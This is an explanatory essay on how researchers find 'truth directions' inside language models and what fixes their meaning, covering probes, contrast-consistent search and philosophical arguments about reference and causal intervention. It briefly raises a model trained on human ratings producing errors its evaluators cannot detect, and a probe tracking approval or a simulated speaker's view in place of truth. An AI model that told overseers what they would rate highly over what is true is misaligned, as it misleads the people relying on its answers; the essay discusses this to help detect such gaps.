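# What fixes the reference of a language model's internal truth feature: causes, training history and interventions

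## Truth probes and the readings that consistency leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. When it processes a statement, its internal state differs in a regular way depending on whether the statement is true or false, and researchers can often detect the difference with a very simple classifier. The classifier may have found where the model represents truth, or it may have found a representation of something else that true statements usually share. Most true statements are also ones that people write down, agree with and repeat when asked, and an internal state that varied with any of these properties would look much like one that varied with truth, at least on easy examples. Philosophers of language have long asked what makes a word stand for one thing rather than another, and several of their answers can be applied,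 some better than others, to what would make a neural network's internal state stand for truth.

### Activations, directions and probes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains to non-specialists how a model processes them. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a long chain of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms each token's numbers separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

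An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it may measure some property, such as whether the text is in French or whether the statement is true.

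A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read such a property from activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard form. They take the activation h at the full stop that ends a statement, subtract the average activation μ, and compute

p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where w is a vector of adjustable weights and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p comes out close to 1 on statements with the label "true" and close to 0 on the rest. The vector w is then the truth direction at that layer. Researchers usually read at the final token because attention carries information only forwards, so no earlier token has the whole statement behind it.

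These probes separate true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on when given plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Such directions can also work on new statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single direction to the activations of the model Qwen3-32B, using statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, together with their negations, and then tested it on 200 other statements in each of 15 models. The scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, where a score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

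A truth feature is a direction or small subspace that separates true statements from false ones. The name does not presuppose that the feature means truth. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. In a car, the position of a dashboard needle is a vehicle, and the amount of fuel in the tank may be its content. Someone could measure the needle's position precisely and still not know whether it showed fuel or oil pressure. Similarly, a probe locates a vehicle without establishing its content. An anchor is any fact that someone proposes as what fixes the content.

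True/false labels alone do not determine what a probe detects. Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" to sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the score fell to about 0, which means that the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. A direction that marked whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result, and on the training sentences it would be indistinguishable from a direction that marked truth. In the middle layers the same kind of probe handles negation correctly, which rules out this confusion there, but the researchers could only establish this by testing negated sentences.

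Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by changing activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Ablation removes their component along a direction. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations on one input with the values they take on another input. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best one for changing it when the property is correlated with others in the activations.

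### Contrast-consistent search

Human-written training labels can be wrong, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find truth without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys certain rules of logic and that few other features inside a model would, so a search for a direction that obeys those rules ought to find truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest test of how far logic alone can identify a truth feature.

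The method starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". This contrast pair amounts to a statement and its negation. The researchers run both texts through the model, collect the activations, and subtract from each group its own average, so that the mere presence of the word "Yes" or "No" no longer tells the groups apart. They then train a probe that assigns a probability p⁺ to the statement and p⁻ to its negation. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

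(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term, the confidence term, penalizes this solution because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS, which is trained without labels, on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

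However, the loss does not determine which end of the direction is the true end. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its negation. Reversing the direction changes every probability p to 1 − p, so the pair becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss stays the same.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 (flip of the row above) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
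| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 (flip of the row above) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The flip leaves the consistency term unchanged, because (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 is p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 with its sign reversed, and squaring removes the sign. The confidence term becomes (1 − max(p⁺, p⁻))². That equals the original term exactly when the two probabilities sum to one, which is why the last two rows of the table differ. The difference reflects a bias towards low probabilities and doesn't help in finding truth. A probe that had to give the same answer to every input would do best by answering 0.4. A later correction takes the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that the flip leaves the loss unchanged in every case.

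Burns and colleagues acknowledged the missing sign. In their evaluation, they used whichever labelling of the two sides gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to find the sign without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a falsehood and joining them with "or" gives a truth. The side where the "and" sentence falls is therefore the false side. This works as long as the model handles "and" and "or" in the ordinary way. One could still defend the flipped labelling by claiming that "and" means *or* in this model and "or" means *and*, since swapping true with false and "and" with "or" together preserves all the logical relations. In practice people use labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers, includes a version of CCS that trains without labels and then uses them to decide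 whether to flip the score.

### Other features with the same loss

The flip is the simplest of many alternatives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is compatible with any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe makes both terms of the loss zero if it outputs 1 for the statement and 0 for its negation when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The theorem establishes only that such probes exist, and a probe restricted to a single direction may be unable to express most of them. Which probe training finds depends on what stands out in the activations. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the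 prompts perfectly by the added word.

Later work has largely supported this and explained why CCS did as well as it did. Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two terms, on five datasets where CCS performs well. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone, but stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone. They found that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth tends to be one of those directions in a carefully built set of contrast pairs. CCS therefore succeeded more because of the choice of data than because of the logic of negation.

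Attempts to fix this have had mixed results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, so that a distracting feature counts for less. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on data with prominent distractions, such as politicians' comments whose accuracy was unrelated to the speaker's political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy, and none was reliable across the tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a technique that searches for labels that are both logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. This technique also depends on what is prominent. When tested on an arbitrary preference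 for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing.

Consistency is still a useful test, because a feature that gave high values to both a statement and its negation would be a poor candidate for truth. But a great many features pass this test, so Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as only one of four requirements on a belief-like representation.

### Reassigning every word at once

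An older argument, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made in the late 1970s, reaches a more sweeping conclusion. Putnam was arguing against the view that our words correspond to a fixed world of objects independent of our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates the argument with three sprinters and three true sentences: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. It then reassigns the names and the predicate together.

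| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "is Jamaican" | applies to Bolt and Powell | applies to Gatlin and Bolt |

"Bolt is Jamaican" is now about Gatlin, and it is true because the shuffled predicate applies to Gatlin. "Powell is Jamaican" is now about Bolt and is also true. "Gatlin is not Jamaican" is now about Powell, and it is true because the predicate no longer applies to him. Every sentence keeps its truth value even though every name now refers to a different person.

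We can reinterpret any language by shuffling all the objects in the world and letting each word apply to the shuffled counterparts of whatever it applied to before. An object falls under the old predicate exactly when its counterpart falls under the new one, so every sentence keeps its truth value. If a theory has any interpretation that makes it true, it therefore has an unintended one that also makes it true. This means that making our sentences true is not enough to fix what they are about. Button's *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* shows that the mathematics involved is very weak and that Putnam's critics cannot easily reject it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, concluded that some further constraint on reference must exist, and Putnam had a reply to those who said that causes supply it. Putnam later gave up the model-theoretic argument, according to the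 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

A reinterpretation of this kind is a global permutation, which reassigns the referents of all terms at once so that every sentence keeps its truth value. It raises a different problem from the worry about probes, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose we apply a global permutation to everything a language model processes, so that "Paris" stands for some other object and "is in France" for some other property. Every statement keeps its truth value, so a feature that separated the true statements from the false ones still does. Comparing a probe's output with the truth values of statements could therefore never reveal the permutation.

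A local rival is a specific property other than truth that matches truth on the cases examined. Under a local rival, "Paris" still means Paris, and only the content of one internal feature is in question. A local rival differs from truth on some statement, which researchers can usually identify and test. Local rivals therefore matter more than global permutations to anyone who wants to use a probe. Permuting reference throughout the universe would not affect an engineer who relies on a truth probe to catch false answers, but a probe that detects popular opinion would miss false answers that most people believe.

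### Five local rivals

The table lists five local rivals. The last two columns give the value the feature should take if it is working correctly, first assuming that it means truth and then assuming the rival reading.

| Reading | What a high value would mean | A statement on which it parts from truth | If it means truth | On the rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped reading | The statement is false | "Paris is in France" | High | Low |
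| Text reading | The training text asserts the statement or makes it likely | "Napoleon was unusually short for his time" | Low | High |
| Approval reading | Human raters would accept the statement | "91 is a prime number", shown to raters in a hurry | Low | High |
| Speaker reading | The speaker whom the model is simulating takes the statement to be true | "The Sun circles the Earth", in the voice of a medieval astronomer | Low | High |
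| Output reading | The model is disposed to answer "yes" or "true" | "Cats are mammals", after an effective instruction to answer every question wrongly | High | Low |

(Napoleon was of about average height, and 91 is 7 times 13.)

A few labelled examples cannot rule out the flipped reading on their own, even though it disagrees with truth about every statement. The feature is high on "Paris is in France", but this only helps establish which end of the direction goes with truth. On the flipped reading, the model is wrong about that statement and every other. Ruling this out requires assuming that the model is mostly right, which is sensible but does not follow from logic or from the activations.

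The text reading has some direct support. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that its probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective fact, because models learn mainly by imitating what people write. *Social Priors* adds suggestive evidence from models fine-tuned on texts that described different versions of the world. Negation lowered the truth-direction scores of claims from the version in a model's own training text and raised the scores of claims from the three competing versions. This held in all 12 cases that could be tested. At most one of the conflicting versions can be true, so the direction was following each model's training text.

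The approval reading is hard to test because people also write the labels. In a set of statements that human judges have marked true or false, the true statements are, almost by construction, the ones human judges find acceptable. Burns and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned that a model trained to produce highly rated text may output errors its evaluators cannot detect.

More is known about the speaker reading. Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random into prompts about film reviews, and the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probes may only have registered whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version that avoids this problem, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always misclassifies texts about companies,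 but did not give her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B gave Alice's answers about companies while classifying other topics correctly. Probes trained with labels may do better. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating what a past era believed from what was false even for that era is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This is evidence against equating the two directions, although the researchers caution that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

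Burns and colleagues argued against the output reading with an experiment that used a misleading preamble full of absurd answers. The preamble cut the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the internal feature evidently did not become less accurate when the answers did. However, correct answers in the preamble had a similar effect on the models, so the preamble may have confused UnifiedQA more than induced it to answer falsely. The experiment shows that the feature can be more accurate than the output, but not that it has nothing to do with producing the output.

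Even a clean mismatch between the feature and the truth can be read in more than one way. Suppose the feature is high on the false statement "Napoleon was unusually short for his time". The feature might mean truth, in which case the model is mistaken about Napoleon, or it might mean that the training text asserts the statement, in which case the model is right. The activations are identical in both cases, so deciding between them requires some further fact about the feature, such as what causes it or what the rest of the network does with it. The following sections discuss proposals about which fact matters, called anchors, each of which has to account for the same five rows.

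## Does a causal theory settle reference, or only add more theory?

Causes might be the further fact that fixes what a feature means. People learn the word "cat" by meeting cats, and cats keep prompting them to use it, while the objects that a shuffled interpretation assigns to the word play no such role. A similar history might connect a network's truth feature to truth. Philosophers call Putnam's reply to this proposal the "just more theory" argument. If it works, causes cannot fix the reference of anything, and experiments that edit a network's activations cannot help either.

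### Reinterpreting the word "causes"

In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) uses his cat, Nana, as an example. If a shuffled interpretation makes "Nana" refer to Fido, the dog next door, and "cat" apply to dogs, the sentence "Nana is a cat" stays true. A causal theorist rejects the shuffled interpretation because cats, not dogs, stand in the right causal relation to the word "cat".

Putnam replied that the causal theory is itself a set of sentences, such as "Cats cause people to say 'cat'". Suppose for simplicity that there are as many cats as dogs, and reinterpret our words using a shuffle that swaps each cat with a dog and leaves people and words where they are. "Cat" now refers to dogs, and "causes" refers to a different relation, causes*, which holds between two things exactly when the first thing's counterpart under the shuffle causes the second's. The sentence now means that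 dogs cause* people to say "cat", which is true because cats cause people to say "cat". Adding the causal theory to our other beliefs therefore does not rule out this interpretation. In Putnam's words, how "causes" can refer uniquely "is as much of a puzzle as how 'cat' can".

Devitt answers that "causes" gets its reference as "cat" does, through a causal relation to what it stands for. The same answer applies to the words used to state it. The causal theorist claims that causation fixes reference, not that a sentence about causation does. Putnam accurately described this view, which he opposed, when he wrote that "the realist claims that reference is fixed by causation itself".

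Lewis makes the point by distinguishing between satisfying a theory and conforming to a constraint. Let C be the constraint that a word refers to whatever causes its use in the right way, and let C-theory be the sentences that state C. An interpretation satisfies C-theory if it makes those sentences true. It conforms to C if the things it assigns to words cause the use of those words in the right way. The dog interpretation satisfies C-theory but does not conform to C, because dogs only cause* people to say "cat". Lewis holds that an interpretation has to conform to C, and that Putnam tested only whether it satisfies C-theory.

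### Why the sceptic wins the debate

Lewis did not think that Putnam had merely overlooked an easy distinction, and he offered two explanations of why the argument seems so strong.

Lewis argues that the rules of this debate favour the sceptic. The sceptic asks how words can have definite referents, and the defender describes a constraint that fixes them. The sceptic replies that the description is no use unless its own words have definite referents, and asks the defender to show that they do. Repeating the original answer begs the question, and a new answer faces the same challenge about its own words. The defender can't win under these rules, but the original answer may still be correct, and the constraint it describes may be what gives its words definite referents.

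Lewis took the other explanation more seriously, but concluded that our intentions do not settle how reference works. On this explanation, language is a human convention, so we can make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words in accordance with it. Lewis objected that such a decision is something we say or think, so it is part of our total theory, and someone could reinterpret it along with everything else. Nothing would then rule out the interpretations that make our theory true, and almost any consistent theory would be true, whatever its author had meant to say about the world.

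His background example shows when stipulation works. A detective who says "Jack the Ripper is whoever committed these murders" can give the new name a referent because "committed" and "murders" already have theirs. The problem arises only when someone tries to introduce the whole vocabulary this way at once.

The argument also seems to prove more than Putnam wanted. He allowed that a mind with a supernatural grasp of objects would escape it, and objected only that such a mind is scientifically disreputable. But a theory of supernatural grasping is also a set of sentences, so the argument should apply to it too. Lewis could not see why holding a cat in one's hands should do less to fix reference than grasping it with "noetic rays".

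Stipulating that a direction in a network means "truth" does not settle its content either. Asking the model what the feature stands for would only produce another sentence that needs interpreting.

### The case for Putnam

Devitt came to think that his reply was incomplete. Causal relations are everywhere, so the word "cat" is causally related to dogs as well as to cats. Someone could therefore define a relation, reference*, that connects "cat" to dogs, and give a causal theory of it. A defender of causal theories has to explain why the difference between reference and reference* matters. Devitt answers that reference helps explain thought and action. A person who thinks "I love that cat" in Nana's presence will stroke Nana, and interpreting the thought as being about dogs does nothing to explain this.

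Putnam also objected to the notion of cause itself. When we say that a spark caused a fire, we pick out the spark as the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Putnam argued that this choice reflects our interests, not the physical world. According to Devitt, the philosopher David Leech Anderson accepts that causation, not a causal theory, would fix reference, but still defends Putnam. Devitt says Anderson finds the real argument in these doubts about whether a substantive and plausible causal theory is possible. Devitt admits that he has nothing interesting to say about the nature of causality, but replies that psychology, economics and history all rely on causal explanation, so the objection would count against them as much as against reference.

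Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, defends the "just more theory" argument against a realist who believes that the world is largely independent of our minds, that true words correspond to it, and that even a theory which passed every possible test might be radically false. The third belief causes the trouble because it requires the realist to separate everything experience could reveal from how the world really is. No experience could then bear on the claim that causation itself ties words to the world, and the realist might as well appeal to magic. Such a realist ends up doubting whether thoughts can be about the world at all. But if that doubt were correct, nobody could express it, so Button concludes that this kind of realism defeats itself.

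Button's defence is serious, but it applies only to people who accept all three beliefs. Someone who studies a network does not need to suppose that a perfect theory might be radically false. She can look at the network, its training text and a map of France, and describe all three in a language she already understands. Like the detective, she wants to interpret one new item and can take the rest of her language for granted.

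Button also points out that causal constraints cannot help fix reference to things that have no causal role, as many philosophers believe of numbers. Someone could shuffle which numbers our number words refer to, leave "cat" and "dog" as they are, and still respect every causal connection between words and objects. A truth feature that also responds to arithmetic raises a similar difficulty, because the fact that 91 is not prime does not cause anyone to write about it in the way that a cat causes someone to write about a cat.

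### What an edit answers

Suppose a researcher steers a model along a truth direction, and its answer to "Is Paris in Australia?" changes from "no" to "yes". Someone could reinterpret all the sentences the model can produce about causes together, but the edit is an event, and it would have changed the answer whatever anyone took the word "causes" to mean. On Lewis's distinction, an interpretation of the feature has to fit what the feature really does, so experiments of this kind do more than add theory.

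This protection extends only to global permutations. The local rivals don't depend on reinterpreting the word "causes", and we can find ordinary causes to support most of them. A truth feature results from facts about the world, from the people who wrote about those facts, and often from raters who rewarded some answers over others. On the text reading, the cause that matters is the writing, and on the approval reading it is the raters' judgement. On the output reading, the edit only made the model more disposed to say "yes". If we say only that causation fixes the feature's content, we haven't said which of these causal relations fixes it.

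The description of the experiment also leaves open whether the researcher intervened on the truth variable. She certainly changed some numbers, but a causal model of the network would base its predictions on the stronger claim that she intervened on that variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines the step from actions to interventions in a general setting and proves that this step is harder than it looks.

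### Actions and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and a rule for each variable that sets its probabilities given the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, do(B = 5) replaces the rule for B with one that always sets B to 5. Interventions are mathematical operations, so somebody has to decide which actions in the world correspond to which interventions.

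Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have a mean of 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Two models fit these data perfectly:

- If A causes B, then A varies around 0 with variance 1, and B equals A plus random noise with variance 1.
- If B causes A, then B varies around 0 with variance 2, and A equals half of B plus random noise with variance 1/2.

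The models predict different results for do(B = 5), so an experiment should decide between them. If A causes B, setting B should leave A's distribution unchanged, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B causes A, A should shift to a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and Omar tries three times to carry out the intervention she proposes. The fourth column of the table gives her responses, and the last column gives the responses available to an opponent who is equally sure that B causes A.

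| Attempt | A afterwards | B afterwards | Sofia: A causes B | Opponent: B causes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean 2, variance 4 | Mean 0, variance 7 | Not do(B = 5), because B still varies | Not do(B = 5), because B still varies |
| 2 | Always 1 | Always 5 | Omar changed A as well | Omar also changed how A responds to B |
| 3 | Mean 0, variance 1 | Always 5 | This is do(B = 5), and the prediction holds | Omar also changed how A responds to B |

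Sofia concludes that she was right, but she accepted an action as the intervention only when the result matched her prediction. Her opponent can likewise keep rejecting actions until A has a mean of 2.5.

Sofia seems to mean that if Omar fixes B at 5 without changing the distribution of A, then A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. That is true whichever way the causation runs, because the condition already includes A's distribution staying the same. Lewis jokes about a theorist who does the same thing, dismissing a counterexample as a misreading because he had intended there to be no counterexamples.

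Her standard is still natural, because it comes straight from the mathematical definition. It counts an action as a given intervention if the action gives the chosen variables their new rules, leaves all other rules unchanged, and adds no dependencies that the arrows do not allow. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets this standard exactly when it produces the results that the model predicts for the intervention. Every model that fits the original observations therefore passes every experimental test, so no experiment can show that its arrows point the wrong way.

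### The impossibility result

One might hope to avoid the circle by writing down some sensible conditions on what counts as an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues take for granted a condition D0, that the action really does give the chosen variables their intended rules, and add four more:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
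- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies the arrows do not allow does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any standard meeting D1 to D4 agrees with Sofia's circular standard about every action that changes the distribution of the variables.

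Omar's second attempt shows why. Suppose we want to count it as do(B = 5), so that it can refute Sofia's model. It produced the results her model predicts for a different intervention, do(A = 1, B = 5), so by D1 it counts as that one. The model predicts different results for the two interventions, so by D2 the attempt cannot count as both. Leaving do(A = 1, B = 5) off the list of interventions that the model covers would not help, because by D3 the list must not matter. The attempt therefore cannot count as do(B = 5) and does not refute Sofia's model. The same reasoning protects any model from refutation, because D4 allows only results that respect the arrows, and an intervention that replaces enough of the model's rules can always reproduce such results.

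A simple causal model of a network might have a truth variable, T, which measures how strongly the network represents a statement as true, and an arrow from T to the network's answer. If researchers edit the activations, see no change in the answer, and conclude without other evidence that they must have disturbed something besides T, they are reasoning as Sofia did. Researchers also reason this way if they decide that an edit changed T, and only T, because the answer changed as they expected.

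### Readings that let a model fail

Anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one of the four conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues describe five ways to do this, and the claim "we intervened on the truth variable" means something different in each.

The single-variable reading drops D2. An action counts as do(B = 5) if it changes B's rule in the intended way and creates no forbidden dependencies, whatever else it does. Omar's second attempt now counts, and it refutes both Sofia's model, under which A should have kept varying around 0, and the opposite model, under which A should have varied around 2.5. This reading makes it easier for an edit to qualify as an intervention on T, because it only has to set T as intended, even if it also changes the network's estimate of how likely the text is. But the model's predictions must then hold for every such edit, so a single edit that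 sets T correctly and garbles the answer refutes the model.

A model that passes this test may still get the direction of causation wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which one variable causes another in the model that generates the data, and each of four available actions changes both variables. They choose the numbers so that the results look exactly like those of interventions on single variables in the reversed model. Anyone who interprets the actions as single-variable interventions will therefore reject the model that generated the data and accept the reversed one.

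The perfect reading drops D1 and allows only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. Each of the other variables must keep its original distribution if it has no causes in the model, and must still depend on its causes if it has some. The form of that dependence may change, which is why a model can fail.

Their example concerns cholesterol, with invented numbers. Suppose that a heart disease score equals, on average, twice a person's LDL cholesterol, minus their HDL cholesterol, and that LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who measures only total cholesterol will find that each extra unit goes with a heart disease score half a unit higher on average, and may propose a model in which total cholesterol is the cause. We can now compare three ways to raise average total cholesterol by one unit.

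| Action | Average heart disease predicted from total cholesterol | Average heart disease that results |
|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Raise both by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the circular reading, only the last action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, so the model is not falsified. On the perfect reading, raising LDL also counts, and its effect falsifies the model.

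A truth direction could, like total cholesterol, combine components that have different effects. One component might track truth and another how often people assert something. Two teams could then raise the total by the same amount through different components and get different answers from the network, and both could say they had intervened on the truth variable. To predict the effects of edits in general, they would have to show that the result does not depend on which component they changed.

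The perfect reading also excludes some common edits. Adding the same vector to every activation raises T by a fixed amount, but T still depends on the statement, so the edit has not cut T off from its causes. Setting T to one fixed value does cut it off, and so does copying in the value from a randomly chosen statement. But when T is fixed, nothing can vary with it, so if the answer has no other cause in the model, it fails the requirement that it still depend on its causes. For the same reason, Omar's third attempt, which fixed B at 5, would not refute Sofia's opponent on this reading.

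The simplest-action reading gives up both D1 and D2. It starts from the single-variable reading and keeps only the simplest action that achieves the intended setting. Jørgensen and colleagues motivate it with a study that pays inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and measures the effect on their hearts. If the participants also start exercising to protect themselves, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. We can't require everything else to stay the same, because smokers will take breaks and carry lighters, and the study is meant to test whether their hearts change. The simplest-action reading rules out the added exercise because smoking while taking up exercise is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

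It is difficult to say what "simplest" means. In another of their examples, a person can go to any of three positions on the left or three on the right. On the left, the middle position gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1, so a model based on random choices predicts a reward of +1 two times in three for going left. If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person picks a left-hand position at random and the prediction holds. If it is the one with the fewest steps, the prediction fails, because the person always goes to the middle position, which is nearest, and gets −1.

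Edits to activations involve a similar choice. The shortest edit that changes a linear probe's output by a given amount is parallel to the probe's weight vector, w. Copying in a whole activation from a randomly chosen false statement usually makes a larger change, but the copied activation is one the network actually produces. Researchers who say they made the simplest change to T need a measure of simplicity that they did not choose because of its results.

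The two remaining readings are less useful here. One drops D4, but under it we can refute only models that leave some pair of variables unconnected, so we could never use it to decide between Sofia and her opponent. The other drops D3 by ranking interventions in an arbitrary order, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not expect it to be useful in itself.

### Where networks differ

Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception at the level of individual neurons. A network is built to be a causal model, and its connections determine the arrows in that model. Researchers therefore know in advance which model is right and what counts as setting a neuron to a given value, and even the circular reading is harmless at that level. This gives edits to activations an advantage over most experiments in medicine or economics.

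The advantage does not automatically carry over to variables such as truth, which researchers define in terms of many neurons. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which a variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and two binary digits encode those values as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The digits are statistically independent, so a causal model with no arrow between them fits the observations. According to that model, setting the second digit to 0 should leave the first equally likely to be 0 or 1. But an experimenter who sets the second digit to 0 by setting the original variable to 1 also sets the first digit to 0, so a single change at the lower level fixes two variables at the higher level. If one digit stood for truth and the other for whether people commonly assert the statement, an edit of this kind could not separate the truth reading from the text reading.

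The ambiguity is even greater when the intervention is a whole course of training. Jørgensen and colleagues consider an intervention meant to make a language model more honest. Developers could train the model on human ratings, or on ratings that another model gives according to written principles. We have no shared intuition that tells us whether these are two versions of one intervention. A causal theory of honesty in language models would have to specify which of the model's other attributes may change along with its honesty.

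## Content from causes: naming, information and asymmetric dependence

A causal theory of reference must specify which causes count. The philosophers Saul Kripke, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor proposed different answers. Kripke traced a word's reference back to the occasion when somebody introduced the word. Dretske looked at what a state reliably indicates, and Fodor asked which of a state's causes the others depend on. All three were writing about human words and thoughts, so applying their theories to a truth feature goes beyond what they claimed.

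### Naming a direction

*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) outlines an account of reference that many philosophers have adopted. On this account, someone fixes a term's reference in an initial dubbing, or baptism, and probably in later "groundings". Speakers then pass on the ability to use the term by talking to one another. It is an alternative to the view, once held by many philosophers, that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Putnam challenged that older view by imagining a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. The liquid fits an ordinary speaker's description of water, yet most philosophers judge that our word "water" does not refer to it.

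Training a probe with labels resembles a baptism, as when someone names a species while pointing at a sample animal. The labelled statements serve as the samples, and the researcher calls the direction she finds "the truth direction".

However, the baptism gives meaning only to the researcher's phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes derived meaning, such as that of "%", which means percent because people agreed to use it that way, from underived meaning, which thoughts supposedly have without any such agreement. A researcher can give a probe's output a derived meaning, much as a manufacturer can print degrees on a thermometer, but this doesn't settle what content the direction itself has.

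The network might instead belong to an older chain, since its training text contains countless uses of the word "true" by people who learned it from earlier speakers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes one standard position, that language models refer because they take part in such communicative chains. Søgaard prefers a mixed view, in which chains explain the reference of proper names and a model's internal structure explains the reference of concepts such as colour. But these chains pass on words, whereas training formed the truth direction from random starting values. Søgaard notes that a theory based only on outside causes cannot account for the influence of those values. An internal feature might still get its reference from the words it helps to produce, but that depends on its effects, which steering can test.

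### The qua problem

Even the researcher's phrase may not have a definite meaning. Any sample belongs to many kinds, so something has to determine which kind she is naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) gives the example of someone who points at a cat and says "I dub this a 'mammal'". The cat is also a feline, soft and orange. The true statements in a probe's training set are likewise statements that reference books print and human raters accept, so the text reading and the approval reading are both possible again.

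The philosopher Max Deutsch argues that ordinary causation already solves the problem. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the heat breaks it, not the acidity. If Adam sees an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he speaks because it is an elephant, and he would have spoken even if the elephant had been quiet. The test for whether a property is causally relevant is whether the effect would still have happened without it.

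Papic replies that too many properties pass this test. Adam would also have stayed silent if the elephant had been microscopic, if it had been on the other side of the world, or if he had not perceived it. This is a problem for naming because a word needs one referent, even though an event can have many relevant causes.

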